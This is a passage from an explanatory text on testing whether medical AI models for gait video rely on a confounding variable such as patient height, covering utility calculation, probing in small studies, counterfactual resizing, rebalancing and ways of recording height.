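The audit is the easiest place to start, because researchers can calculate utility from just a table of heights and diagnoses. In the earlier example, patients average 1.68 m and controls 1.74 m. If the groups are the same size and researchers divide everyone at 1.71 m, about 63% of the shorter people are patients, and the utility of height is 0.05. The year and the image size had about the same utility in the skin photographs, although scores from different datasets are only roughly comparable. To measure detectability, researchers would train a second model to estimate height from the clips, separately for patients and controls.

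Probing is harder in a small study. If a network's last layer has 512 values and the study has 25 participants, a linear probe can fit their heights perfectly even if the values are random. The probe should therefore be judged by its error on people it wasn't trained on, but with so few participants, the estimate of that error is very uncertain. Here too, all clips of one person should go in the same set, either training or test.

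Resizing the skeleton is already a simple counterfactual test for a model that uses keypoints, but it leaves out height's effects on movement, such as the slower steps that tend to go with longer legs. A generative model like the one for the brain scans could include those effects, but it would have to learn them from people of many heights. For raw video, enlarging the picture is a poor substitute because it also makes the camera seem closer.

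Rebalancing depends on having enough varied examples of the rare combinations. If 95 of 100 patients are short and 95 of 100 controls are tall, researchers must show the model each of the five tall patients 19 times as often as each short one, and the network could memorise those five. Müller and Berens selected their X-rays from a collection of nearly 40,000 patients, so their rare group was far more varied. A clinic with only five tall patients would do better to film more tall patients.

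If nobody recorded height, researchers can look it up in the medical records or ask the participants. Estimating it from the video is less reliable because camera distance and stooping affect how tall a person appears. The recording site is usually easier to find out, and the gait laboratories' data show that it is worth testing in the same way.
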